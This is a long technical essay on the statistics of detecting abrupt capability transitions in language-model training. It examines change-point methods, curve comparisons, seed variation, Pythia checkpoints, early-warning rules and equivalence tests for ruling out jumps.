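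They conclude that a phase in which the model organises its grammar culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000 of about 30,800. Their main evidence for this timing comes from two change-point methods applied to the gap between the two sentences' perplexities (a measure of how badly the model predicts them). They also cite changes in the model's attention weights at steps 4,000 to 6,000.

One method, called CUSUM, chooses the split where the average gap before and the average gap after differ most. Unlike standard CUSUM, it gives no extra weight to splits with many checkpoints on both sides. On a steady rise the difference is R/2 at every split, so noise determines which split is chosen. The difference is noisiest near the ends, where one of the averages covers few checkpoints. With 19 checkpoints, its standard deviation is 1.03 times that of the noise at a single checkpoint when one side has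 only one checkpoint, and 0.46 times in the middle.

The method also tends to pick a split at one end of the allowed range when a smooth curve bends. The largest difference comes at the earliest allowed split if the score rises quickly and then levels off, and at the latest if it rises slowly and then faster.

The reported breaks match this pattern. 41 of the 67 are at or before step 2,300, and 19 are at or after step 20,000. Only two fall between steps 5,000 and 7,000. For the 34 categories that the model got right from early on, the average break is at step 7,351, but this describes hardly any of them, since only 3 have a break between steps 2,300 and 20,000.

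The second method used the ruptures package, and its breaks fall at only five steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. The package tests only every fifth position by default, which could explain this. If the software could place breaks at only a few steps, then categories sharing a break is weak evidence that the model learned them at the same time.

| Pattern | Categories | Average CUSUM break | Average ruptures break |
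|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods often put the break at different steps for individual categories too. For one type of question, *wh_island*, CUSUM puts it at step 350 and `ruptures` at step 9,750. For *causative* verbs, CUSUM puts it at step 30,000 and `ruptures` at step 8,200.

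Manna and colleagues prefer CUSUM because it separates the three patterns more clearly, and they report a significant difference between the patterns (p = 0.0006). Part of that difference arises because they used the same data to define the groups and to test them. They put a category in the "wrong early, right late" group because its average gap changed sign between the early and late checkpoints, and then found that the largest shift came later in that group than in the others.

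Their learning rate further complicates the timing. The listed warm-up lasts 32,000 steps, longer than the part of the run they studied. At step 6,000 the learning rate was only 19% of its maximum and still rising, so some of the acceleration around that point could come from larger weight updates.

### Why a step and a steep logistic curve tie

Instead of searching for breaks, researchers can fit several complete curves and ask which fits best. A common choice is between a straight line, a logistic curve and a step. Since curves with more parameters can fit more closely, the comparison uses a score that penalises parameters. For n points, k parameters and squared error E, two such scores are

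AICc = n ln(E/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n ln(E/n) + k ln n

A lower score is better. A step has four parameters: the low level, the high level, the position and the noise variance. A logistic curve has a fifth, its steepness.

If every checkpoint is on one of the two flat parts, a steep enough logistic curve passes as close to every point as the step does, so E is the same for both. The step does better on both scores because it has one fewer parameter, and the size of its lead depends only on the number of points.

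| Points | Step's lead in AICc | Step's lead in BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 154 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Here a lead of 4 or 5 in AICc is no evidence of how fast the model learned, because the step and the logistic curve differ only where nobody measured. Many readers would still take it as fair support for the step. The larger models of Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, and with so few, a step leads by more than 4 whenever the rise falls between two of them.

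For fits across layers, Rahbar treats the data as consistent with both a step and a logistic curve unless the step's AICc is lower by at least 4. This safeguard works for a model with 24 layers, where the step's AICc is lower by about 3 when the two fit equally well. It fails for Pythia-70M, whose six layers give only seven points, because the step's AICc is then lower by 42 even when the two fit equally well.

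A tie also makes the fitted steepness meaningless. When no point falls inside the rise, making the logistic curve steeper always brings it slightly closer to the two flat levels and reduces the squared error, so the best fit has infinite steepness. Fitting software stops at the user's limit or when the improvement becomes too small to register. Rahbar set the limit at 300, and 116 of 504 fits across finished models (23%) reached it. Some of these were abrupt transitions, but many came from heavily corrupted inputs on which the probes were close to chance.

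The index values on either side of the step-256 break have the same problem. By Rahbar's formula, the transition width is 4.39/β layers, so an index of 39.57 gives a width of 0.11 layers and 66.02 gives 0.07. Probe accuracy is measured only at whole layers, so it can't distinguish widths this small. One table in the paper suggests that the unit may be a fraction of the network's depth, which would make the widths 2.7 and 1.6 layers. Even then, a few fits at the limit can dominate the average. If one fit in eleven moved from near zero to 300, the average would rise by 27, which is about the size of the reported change.

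A range of widths is more informative than a single steepness. If 98% of the rise falls between two checkpoints a doubling apart, a paper can report a width of "at most half a doubling". Reporting "steepness 300" would suggest more precision than the data support.

The curve that wins a comparison may also describe the learning poorly. If a model learns at a constant rate, with T at step 2,000, and its scores are recorded without noise at Rahbar's 19 checkpoints, a curve with a single jump between steps 1,000 and 2,000 explains 92% of the variation in the scores. A high share of explained variation therefore doesn't show that learning was abrupt, and a fair comparison has to include a constant-rate curve.

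### Noise that carries over between checkpoints

Most change-point methods treat the noise at each checkpoint as independent. But each checkpoint's weights develop from the previous checkpoint's, so a fluctuation can last across several checkpoints. A few neighbouring scores may then all be high by chance, which looks like a shift in the average.

A common model for such noise is AR(1), in which each deviation is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new random part. If φ is 0.5, the average of a long series has three times the variance it would have with independent noise, so 154 equally spaced checkpoints would estimate an average about as precisely as 51 independent ones.

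Lund and colleagues show how much this can matter, using annual temperatures in central England from 1900 to 2020.

| Model of the temperatures | p-value for a break in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Constant average, independent noise | below 0.000001 |
| Constant average, AR(1) noise | 0.31 |
| Straight-line trend, AR(1) noise | about 0.04 |

They prefer the last model because it includes both features. The evidence for a break in the same temperatures goes from overwhelming to absent to borderline as the model changes. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), which analyses the temperature series at greater length, also warns that small changes in assumptions can change the result.

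Estimating φ is difficult because real shifts look like noise that persists from one point to the next. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) compares four estimates of φ for the ratio of annual rainfall in two Massachusetts cities. They range from 0.547, when the calculation ignores shifts in the average, to −0.268 with another method. Allowing for three known shifts gives 0.273. Someone may dismiss a real jump as noise if their estimate is too high, or report a false jump if it is too low.

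Romano, Rigaill and Runge (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, introduced DeCAFS, a method that allows the mean to drift between abrupt changes and models the noise as AR(1). They found that default methods can greatly overcount breaks when either drift or autocorrelated noise is present. DeCAFS suits training runs better because it doesn't force a drifting score into flat segments. But it assumes that drift and noise carry-over (φ) are the same from each point to the next. On a doubling schedule, one interval may last 8 steps and another 64,000, so the drift between checkpoints could differ greatly, and φ should be smaller across longer gaps.

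### Searching many tasks and metrics

Across 67 tasks with independent noise, a method with a 5% false-alarm rate per task would find about three false breaks on average, and at least one 97% of the time. Trying several metrics, checkpoint subsets or penalties produces more false breaks, unless the analyst corrects for the extra comparisons.

Breaks at the same step in many tasks are less convincing than they look, because every task uses the same checkpoints. If one checkpoint is unusually good or bad by chance, many scores may shift together. Agreement between seeds is stronger evidence because each seed produces its own fluctuations, but a shared schedule can still push their breaks to the same step.

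A small change in the penalty can add or remove a break. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that finds the best breaks for a range of penalties. Researchers could use it to report the range over which a break remains, which would show whether the result depends on one convenient setting.

### Testing a jump against a smooth curve

Some tests take a smooth curve as the starting assumption. Müller and Stadtmüller (1999), in *Discontinuous Versus Smooth Regression*, compare scores that are one point apart, two points apart, and so on. Let Zₖ be the average squared difference between scores k points apart. For small k,

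Zₖ ≈ 2σ² + γ × k/n

where σ² is the noise variance and γ is the sum of the squared jump sizes. Noise adds 2σ² at every distance. A jump of size c adds c² to each pair of scores on either side of it, and there are k such pairs at distance k. Plotting Zₖ against k/n therefore gives a line whose slope estimates γ. A smooth rise adds a term that grows with k², and a second version of the test allows for it. If γ is clearly above zero, the test rejects a smooth curve.

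The test needs equally spaced points, independent noise and a lot of data. In simulations, Müller and Stadtmüller found good power with 1,000 points but relatively low power with 30 or 100 when the noise was high. Checkpoints at exact doublings are equally spaced on a log axis, but a run rarely has more than about 20 such checkpoints. Pythia's full set of 154 checkpoints is not equally spaced on either a linear or a log axis.

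They applied the test to a dispute over whether infants grow in sudden spurts, using one boy's length on 30 consecutive days. The estimate of γ was 0.70 cm², equivalent to a single overnight jump of 0.84 cm, and it was 20 standard errors above zero. They caution that 30 points is few for a test based on large-sample approximations, and that more frequent measurements would probably show a short period of fast growth instead of a true discontinuity. So even a very strong rejection of smoothness applies only at the spacing of the data.

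### Simulating smooth learning on the real schedule

Published thresholds assume conditions that few training runs meet. Anyone can replace them by simulating smooth learning on the actual checkpoints and counting how often the method finds a break. Lund and colleagues describe the same approach for a test with a trend, where 10,000 simulated series without a break supplied the threshold. For a training run, the steps are:

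1. Take the study's real checkpoint steps, number of test questions, tasks and seeds.
2. Choose several smooth curves with about the same start and end as the real scores, such as a constant-rate curve, a straight line and a logistic curve four doublings wide.
3. Add random noise for the limited number of questions, and lasting noise estimated from repeated runs or a densely sampled stretch of training.
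4. Run the whole analysis on each simulated data set, with the same cost function, penalty, minimum segment and candidate positions. If the study picked its most striking task or metric, do the same here.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and record how often the method finds a break and where.

Part of the answer can be calculated without random simulation. The table shows the results of applying the squared-error cost and the BIC penalty to three smooth curves on Pythia's schedule, with no minimum segment length. The 19 checkpoints are the ones Rahbar used. Each entry gives the position of the first false break and the rise, in noise standard deviations, above which it appears.

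| Smooth curve | 19 checkpoints | All 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain at every step | between 32,000 and 64,000; rise above 2.6 | near 67,000; rise above 1.0 |
| Constant rate, T = 2,000 | between 1,000 and 2,000; rise above 1.4 | between 1,000 and 2,000; rise above 1.0 |
| Same gain with every doubling | between 256 and 512; rise above 2.0 | between 1,000 and 2,000; rise above 1.5 |

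If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% with noise of 2 points, the rise is 20 standard deviations, and all three curves show a break on both schedules. A break in the score for an ability the model clearly learned is therefore no evidence that the learning was abrupt. The break's position is also unreliable. For a score that gains the same amount with every doubling of training steps, adding checkpoints moves the break from around step 256 to around step 1,000.

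Simulating the largest rise within a stated factor of training is more useful. If the real scores rose by 30 points within one doubling, and only 4 of 1,000 simulated constant-rate runs rose that much, the data are strong evidence against constant-rate learning. Learning could still have been smooth, because when checkpoints are a doubling apart, a logistic curve half a doubling wide can give almost the same scores as a step.

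## What repeated and densely logged runs show

No statistical test can recover what happened between two checkpoints, but extra training runs can help. Repeats with other seeds show how much the timing and outcome of learning vary by chance. Runs tested every few steps show how fast a score rose. Most of this evidence comes from small models, because few people can afford to train a large one thirty times.

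### Averages over runs that jump at different times

Averaging over seeds reduces noise, but it can turn sudden jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose the score in each run jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, and that step differs between seeds. The average score at step t is then the share of runs that have already jumped. If the jumps are spread evenly on a log scale over four doublings of the step count (a factor of 16), the average takes 3.2 doublings to rise from 10% to 90%, even though each run jumps in a single step.

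If each run follows a logistic curve instead, the average mixes the speed of learning with the differences in timing. Let s be the same in every run, and let the midpoints have a standard deviation of σ on the natural-log axis. If we treat the slope of the average curve as a distribution over log time, its variance is

π²s²/3 + σ²

The first term comes from how long each run takes to learn, and the second from how much the timing of learning varies between runs. For a transition one doubling wide, the two terms are equal when σ is 0.29, meaning a typical run is early or late by a factor of about 1.33. At larger σ, differences in timing account for most of the average curve's width.

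Psychologists have argued about this for much longer than machine learning researchers have. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces the objection to group averages to the 1930s. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that the gradual learning curve in many conditioning experiments is an artefact of averaging, and that individual animals usually change abruptly.

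Individuals don't always show a jump, though. Harris took the kind of curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested and fitted it to individual rats' trial-by-trial responses. Many rats began responding late, but their response rate then rose relatively gradually. A model in which the strength of learning grows smoothly, and the rat doesn't respond until it reaches a threshold, fitted the data equally well. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* adds that telling steps from a smooth curve takes a very large number of observations.

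### Aligning runs on the event

The usual remedy is to align the runs on the event before averaging them. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners whose accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% at different times. The ordinary average rose smoothly, but the jump reappeared when they renumbered each learner's blocks of trials to start from the block where a long streak of high scores began, and averaged again. In two experiments where people had to discover a rule for sorting images, the same method showed accuracy rising by about 40 points from one block of six trials to the next.

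Alignment can exaggerate a jump because the block just before the event must have a low score, or the event would have started earlier. For example, a learner might get 75% of answers right throughout and never improve. If we align on the start of a run of blocks that each have at least five of six answers right, the block before the run will average 59% and the first block of the run 89%, an apparent jump of 30 points. Smith and Ell checked for this effect with simulated learners and found almost none of it in their human data, because people were close to chance before the event and so rarely reached the criterion by luck.

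Someone aligning training runs can avoid this problem by splitting the test questions in half. The first half determines the checkpoint at which each run counts as having learned the skill, and the second measures how much the score rose there. Chance fluctuations on the first half then can't inflate the rise measured on the second, though the runs still can't be aligned more precisely than the interval between checkpoints.

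### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Repeated runs can also differ in whether they learn at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden gain or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

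The clusters could have been an artifact of exact match, which marks an answer wrong if any of its tokens is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous counterpart of exact match, and averaged that over the test. The runs still formed two clusters.

They found something similar in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies of the model, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights, and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The final MMLU accuracies formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. The loss on MMLU was also clustered (p < 0.001), whereas the distribution of loss on the training text had a single peak. Guessing gives 25%, so the copies near 0% were not producing valid answers. The clusters therefore mostly separate copies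 that had relearned the answer format from copies that had not.

Clusters in the final scores are weak evidence of how quickly runs learned. If every successful run climbed steadily for half of training and finished climbing before the last step, while every failed run stayed at zero, the final scores would form two clusters even though the learning was gradual. Clusters do show that runs rarely end with intermediate scores, so an average over seeds describes individual runs poorly.

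Scores from partway through training are more informative about learning speed. If the runs learn at times spread evenly over D doublings, and each takes W doublings to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, about W/D of the runs will be partway up at a checkpoint in the middle of that period. Running many seeds can therefore partly make up for sparse checkpoints. If intermediate scores are as rare during the learning period as at the end, the transitions are narrow.

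### Ten seeds of each Pythia model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten seeds of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. They tested four tasks, each with a single prompt. In the copying task, the prompt gives a string and then repeats it without its last token, which the model has to supply. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the right token the highest probability.

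All ten seeds of the two largest models learned to copy by the end of training, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. The timing varied widely among the seeds that learned, and larger models learned earlier on average. If those averages include only the successful seeds, they understate the effect of size, because they omit the small-model seeds that would have taken longest.

Baherwani and colleagues dated each event to the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the ability and the one before it. For late events, the midpoint is at most 500 steps off, which hardly matters. For an event between steps 512 and 1,000, it could be off by nearly a third of the estimated step number. Even small models learned one of the four tasks, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, early in training, so its dates are the least reliable.

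They also plotted the probability of the right token, a continuous score. In the runs they show, it stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. When such a rise comes late in Pythia's training, it limits the speed of the change much more tightly than the early induction-head results do. For example, a rise between steps 50,000 and 51,000 happened while the step count grew by a factor of at most 1.02.

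But that speed is for a single prediction. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability rises sharply at different steps for different prompts of the same task, so a score averaged over a few hundred prompts would rise more slowly than the probability on any one of them.

To find out what changed inside the models, they copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it. An attention pattern is the set of weights that sets how much a head draws on each earlier token. They copied one head's pattern at a time, kept the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token, and then copied all 16 together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

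The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the task needed, apart from attending to the right positions. The heads were chosen on the same prompt used to measure the improvement, so the measured improvement is probably somewhat inflated. The experiment also doesn't show how fast the attention patterns formed.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring speed. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps with four seeds, following the Pythia recipe on different text. They tested the models every ten steps, which is a spacing of 1% at step 1,000. They compared when abilities appeared after different kinds of preliminary training but didn't report transition widths, which could be estimated from logs like these. Copying did not appear in any of the models within 5,000 steps.

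### Separate drops in the loss

Artificial tasks make it easier to see what a model has learned at each moment. In one of their tasks, Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer to produce 16 output bits from 16 random input bits. Each output bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The model had to learn which three separately for each output bit.

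The total loss had long plateaus with sharp drops between them. Each drop came from the model learning the rule for one output bit. In the most closely examined drop, two attention heads spread their attention over nearly all the inputs at step 2,500 and had focused on the right ones by step 3,000. If the drop fell within those 500 steps, it spanned at most a factor of 1.2 in step count, or about a quarter of a doubling. A power-of-two schedule has no checkpoint between steps 2,048 and 4,096, so it would merge this drop with any others in that interval.

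How abruptly the model learned here depended on how hard the right inputs were to find. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the model's attention towards those inputs, it learned smoothly and almost at once. In a second task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with longer rows, which contain more irrelevant cells, it stayed flat and then dropped. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but the same nudge cut the plateau to about 100 steps.

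In models trained on ordinary text, the average loss may hide drops like these, which is why Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA.

### Thirty repeats of one run

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed, on an artificial language in which some passages repeat. The event was the point when copying lowered the loss on repeated text by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. It came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed.

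All the reported times are multiples of 25, so Howe probably tested the models every 25 steps, which is less than 0.5% of the steps taken before the event. That is often enough to measure the width of the transition, but Howe doesn't report one. The closest figure is the lead time of a warning rule based on the training loss, which triggered a median of 50 steps before the event. Howe describes this rule as detecting a drop already in progress. Copying also improved a little before its steep rise, so the transition could be wider than 50 steps.

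Under the W/D formula, 30 seeds could put a tight limit on the width even with sparse logging. The event times cover a factor of 1.31, or 0.39 doublings. Suppose each run had a single checkpoint, at step 6,500, and none of the 30 was partway up at that step. The 95% upper limit on the share of runs partway up would then be 9.5%, which limits the width to about 0.04 doublings, or 170 steps. This assumes that the event times are spread evenly, but the limit is far tighter than one run with checkpoints at every doubling could give.

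#### A warning 975 steps ahead

Howe mainly asked whether the event could be forecast. The best early sign was the previous-token head, which induction heads rely on. Its score passed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and the runs passed this mark in almost the same order as they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The loss rule ranked the runs equally well but gave almost no warning.

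To look for false alarms, Howe trained another 15 models that couldn't learn to copy. Ten trained on text without repeats, and five had only one layer. None triggered the warning. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence, although Howe calls the rate "certified".

Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs, predicting that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning. The prediction held in all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with fewer repeats, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

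The rule failed in two other experiments that Howe designed to challenge it:

- In a language where looking at the previous token is useful even without copying, the warning went off in all ten runs that couldn't learn to copy. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time removed these false alarms.
- Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between warning and event more than twice as long, so a forecast of 975 steps no longer worked.

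The ratio between the two times was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the event typically came at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. Howe turned this into a new rule, which was right for all five test runs with an unfamiliar learning rate. The stable ratio is also a good reason to compare these runs on a log axis, where the gap between warning and event is about the same length in fast and slow runs.

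A factor of 1.19 is a quarter of a doubling, so with checkpoints at every doubling, about one run in four would have a checkpoint between the warning and the event. Yet the public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 each include one where the previous-token head had formed but copying had not. If the ratio were also 1.19 in those models, and copying was equally likely to appear anywhere between the checkpoints on either side of it, on a log scale, the chance of this happening in all three families would be under 1%. The gap is therefore probably wider in real language models than in Howe's small ones.

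Howe also stopped defining the event as the point where a run reaches half its highest score, because a single extreme value late in training could shift that point. Such a value can also change a transition's measured width, so a paper that reports widths should state how it set the final level.

### What stays the same between runs

The order in which models learn things often varies less than the timing. Language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters go through similar phases, even when their architectures and training data differ. Their predictions first reflect how common each word is, then which words tend to follow one another, and then patterns in longer and longer sequences.

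This regularity has limits. In the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, different seeds learned the output bits in different orders. No bit was more common than the others or required learning another first, so chance could determine the order. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions and found that different seeds learned different rules from the same kind of data. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct grammatical rule to nearly every test sentence, while some consistently applied a simpler, wrong one.

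If one skill always appears before another, the first skill's appearance is the signal to start saving checkpoints more often. But a consistent order doesn't show that any of the changes was fast.

### Single problems in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers another way to study the changes behind an average. When developers use it to train models to reason, the model writes out an answer and gets a reward only if the final result is right. The average reward over thousands of problems usually rises gradually, but this doesn't show whether the model learns each problem gradually.

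Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, argue that later in training a language model learns problems one at a time, through sharp transitions. Their evidence comes from a toy system without a neural network, in which a learner finds routes between 128 pairs of points in a web of 800 and strengthens the links that led to success. The plotted accuracy on individual pairs rises along steep S-curves, and route lengths vary most in the middle of each rise.

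Hu and colleagues compare this peak in variation to a phase transition in physics, but they explain it by the mix of failed attempts and several new routes that occurs while the learner is partly successful. That mix would occur however long the partly successful stage lasted, so the peak adds little to the accuracy curves as evidence of how fast the learner improved. The plots also show only some of the pairs that the learner mastered late.

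Hu and colleagues also report results for a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When it trained on one problem alone, its reward, averaged over four steps at a time, followed a smooth S-curve. When it trained on many problems, it learned some and later forgot them, as the toy system did. On 512 of the training problems, its first-attempt success rate rose from 44% at the start to 50% at step 100 and 60% at step 1,800. These averages could hide sharp rises on single problems, but Hu and colleagues demonstrate such rises only in the toy system.

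### Do transitions take up at least 5% of log training steps?

One tentative claim from an online AI safety forum is that all known phase transitions, including S-shaped drops in loss, take up more than about 5% of training when time is measured by the logarithm of the step. For a transition from step a to step b in a run of N steps, that share is ln(b/a)/ln N.

On a log scale, 5% of Pythia's 143,000-step run is a factor of 1.81 in step count, or 0.86 doublings. A power-of-two schedule has at most one checkpoint inside a transition that narrow. An intermediate score there would rule out a single jump but not two smaller jumps, one on each side of the checkpoint, so the schedule can't show that such a transition was gradual.

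The table compares the claim with changes whose start and end are known at least roughly.

| Change | Steps | Factor of training | Share of log steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy in grokking (Power and colleagues) | 100,000 to nearly 1,000,000 | about 10 | about 17% |
| Induction heads in small models (Olsson and colleagues) | about 1,000 to 3,000 | about 3 | about 12% |
| Copying in Pythia (Howe) | between 512 and 1,000 | at most 1.95 | at most 5.6% |
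| Test performance in grokking (Nanda and colleagues) | about 9,400 to 14,000 | about 1.5 | at most 4.2% |
| One output bit in the 16-bit task (Baherwani and colleagues) | between 2,500 and 3,000 | at most 1.2 | at most 2.3% |

The last two rows are below 5%, so the claim is false as a general rule. The Pythia row is inconclusive because the missing checkpoints allow any width up to 5.6%. Single predictions can change much faster. A rise between steps 50,000 and 51,000 takes up less than 0.2% of Pythia's log steps. The claim is more accurate for scores that combine many prompts or skills, which are the scores most papers plot.

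The 5% threshold also depends on the unit of time. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the induction-head change runs from about 1 to 3 billion tokens out of 10 billion, which is 12% of the run in log steps but only 4.8% in log tokens. For Pythia, 5% of the run is a factor of 1.81 in training if measured in log steps and 3.7 if measured in log tokens. Extending a run also lowers the percentage, even if the transition itself stays the same. Giving the width as a factor of training avoids both problems, provided the batch size is constant.

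## What evidence would support the absence of a jump

One large rise between two close checkpoints is enough to show that a score jumped. Showing that a score never jumped is harder because that claim covers every interval of the run, including the steps that nobody saved. No test can establish the strictest version of the claim, but more test questions or a little extra training is enough to establish weaker versions.

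### Why no test can rule out a discontinuity

A run that improves gradually between two checkpoints and a run that jumps between them in a single step can have the same accuracy at every checkpoint. Their measured scores then differ only by chance, so a test with a 5% false positive rate will detect only 5% of such jumps.

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) proves a more general version of this result. Its main example is the regression discontinuity design, in which economists estimate a programme's effect from a sudden change at a cutoff. In Chicago, for instance, a reading score determined which pupils were eligible for summer school, so a jump in later test scores at that cutoff would measure summer school's effect. But a continuous curve can be steep enough to look like a jump, even with data from pupils arbitrarily close to the cutoff. If any continuous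 curve is allowed as the smooth alternative, the paper shows that the tests economists normally use can't detect a jump more often than they raise a false alarm. A test that starts by assuming a jump can't establish continuity either.

The impossibility disappears if the curve's slope has a known finite bound on each side of the cutoff. For the summer schools, Bertanha and Moreira consider it reasonable to assume a slope below 1, so each extra point on the reading test goes with less than one extra point on the later test.

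A training run could have a similar limit. Suppose accuracy can change by at most 20 points per doubling of the step count, apart from any jump. If it rises by 50 points over one doubling, at least 30 of those points must come from a jump. If it rises by 15 points, there may have been no jump, or a jump of up to 35 points, because a gradual decline could have cancelled 20 of them.

The limit on the slope has to come from outside the data, because the checkpoints don't show the slope between them. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) deals with a case closer to checkpoints, with measurements only at separate points, and its method also needs a known limit, though on how sharply the curve bends. Economists also know where the cutoff is. In training, we know this only for planned changes, such as the step at which the learning rate starts to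 fall. An unplanned jump could come anywhere, and limiting the slope everywhere would assume that there is no jump, which is what we want to show.

### A claim with a size and a span

Checkpoints can support a claim that a metric never rose by more than D while the step count grew by a factor of r. For example, D could be 10 points of accuracy and r could be 1.5. A steep smooth rise would violate this claim just as a discontinuity would, so testing it doesn't require telling the two apart.

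The limit D should depend on what the claim is for. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting such limits at the smallest effect that would matter. In a safety case, that could be the smallest rise that would use up the safety margin.

The factor r has to fit the checkpoint schedule, because a fast rise that straddles a checkpoint is split between two intervals, and neither shows its full size. If each checkpoint comes at twice the step count of the last, a claim about every factor of 2 therefore needs a limit on the total rise over any two consecutive intervals. Limits on single intervals are enough only for jumps that fall between two neighbouring checkpoints, which includes any jump within a single training step.

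### What it helps to assume that the score never falls

Even if we knew the exact score at every checkpoint, we would need an assumption about the steps in between. The simplest is that the score never falls. Let L and R be neighbouring checkpoints, and let a and b be two steps between them, with a before b. Then

f(L) ≤ f(a) ≤ f(b) ≤ f(R)

and so f(b) − f(a) can't be larger than f(R) − f(L). If accuracy is 40% at L and 44% at R, any jump between them is at most 4 points. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs under Monotonicity* (2020) combines the same assumption with a slope limit to draw conclusions about the size of a jump at a known cutoff. An upper limit on the jump doesn't need the slope limit.

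Without this assumption, the checkpoints don't limit how large a jump could have been. Accuracy could have risen from 40% to 90% in one step and then fallen to 44% before the next checkpoint.

Some measures fall during training. Howe's induction score in the smallest Pythia model fell by more than half after its peak. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* lists earlier findings that the effective rank of a model's representations (roughly, how many independent directions its internal activity uses) drops sharply, recovers and later decreases again. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that models resemble human readers less closely after an early transition.

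A weaker and often more realistic assumption is that all the falls inside an interval add up to at most B points. No rise inside the interval can then exceed the net rise plus B. If B is 3 points, the limit in the example goes from 4 points to 7. A densely logged run of a similar model could supply a value for B. The sparse checkpoints are a poor guide because, although a clear fall between two of them disproves the "never falls" assumption, a steady rise across all of them doesn't rule out short dips in between.

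### Why a non-significant test is not enough

We also don't know the exact scores, because every test has a limited number of questions. People often wrongly conclude from a non-significant change-point test that there was no jump. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can only count against the hypothesis of no effect.

A non-significant result may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a jump. Suppose two checkpoints are each tested on a different set of 500 questions and get about half of them right. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.8 standard errors, or 8.9 points, and it misses smaller differences more often. Searching many possible positions for a jump requires a stricter threshold, so it misses real jumps more often still.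 A non-significant result should not count as evidence of smooth learning on its own, because researchers could make one more likely by asking fewer questions.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that a rise of D or more occurred, and supports the absence of such a rise only if the data contradict that assumption. A test with little data usually can't support that conclusion.

*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) develops equivalence tests for a similar problem. Economists often compare a group affected by a new policy with an unaffected group, and need to know that the two followed parallel trends before the policy. The starting assumption is that the largest of several differences is at least δ, and rejecting it supports the claim that all of them are smaller than δ.

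Dette and Schumann's simplest test adapts easily to checkpoints. For each interval, the measured rise plus 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% upper limit. If that limit is below D in every interval, the data support the claim that no interval has a rise above D. The test needs no correction for the number of intervals, because if the claim is false, at least one interval has a true rise of D or more, and that interval has at most a 5% chance of passing. Dette and Schumann warn that the test is conservative, so it often fails to support a true claim, and they offer a more powerful version based on simulated data. If no D is an obvious choice, they suggest reporting the smallest value that would pass.

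A test that includes a size threshold isn't necessarily an equivalence test. *Detecting relevant changes in the mean of non-stationary processes* (2018) tests whether an average always stays within a distance c of its starting value. Its null hypothesis is that the average does, so failing to reject the null doesn't show that the change was small.

### How many test questions this takes

With 19 checkpoints there are 18 intervals. The table assumes accuracy near 50%, where the noise is greatest. The second column applies when each checkpoint is tested on different questions, and the third when all are tested on the same ones. The third column uses a rule of thumb explained below.

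| Quantity | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a rise, 500 questions | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Margin for the single claim "no rise above D", 500 questions | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Joint 95% margin for 18 separate limits, 500 questions | 8.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Questions needed for a joint margin of 5 points | about 1,500 | about 770 |
| Questions needed for an 80% chance of supporting "no rise above 5 points" if the score is flat | about 3,000 | about 1,500 |

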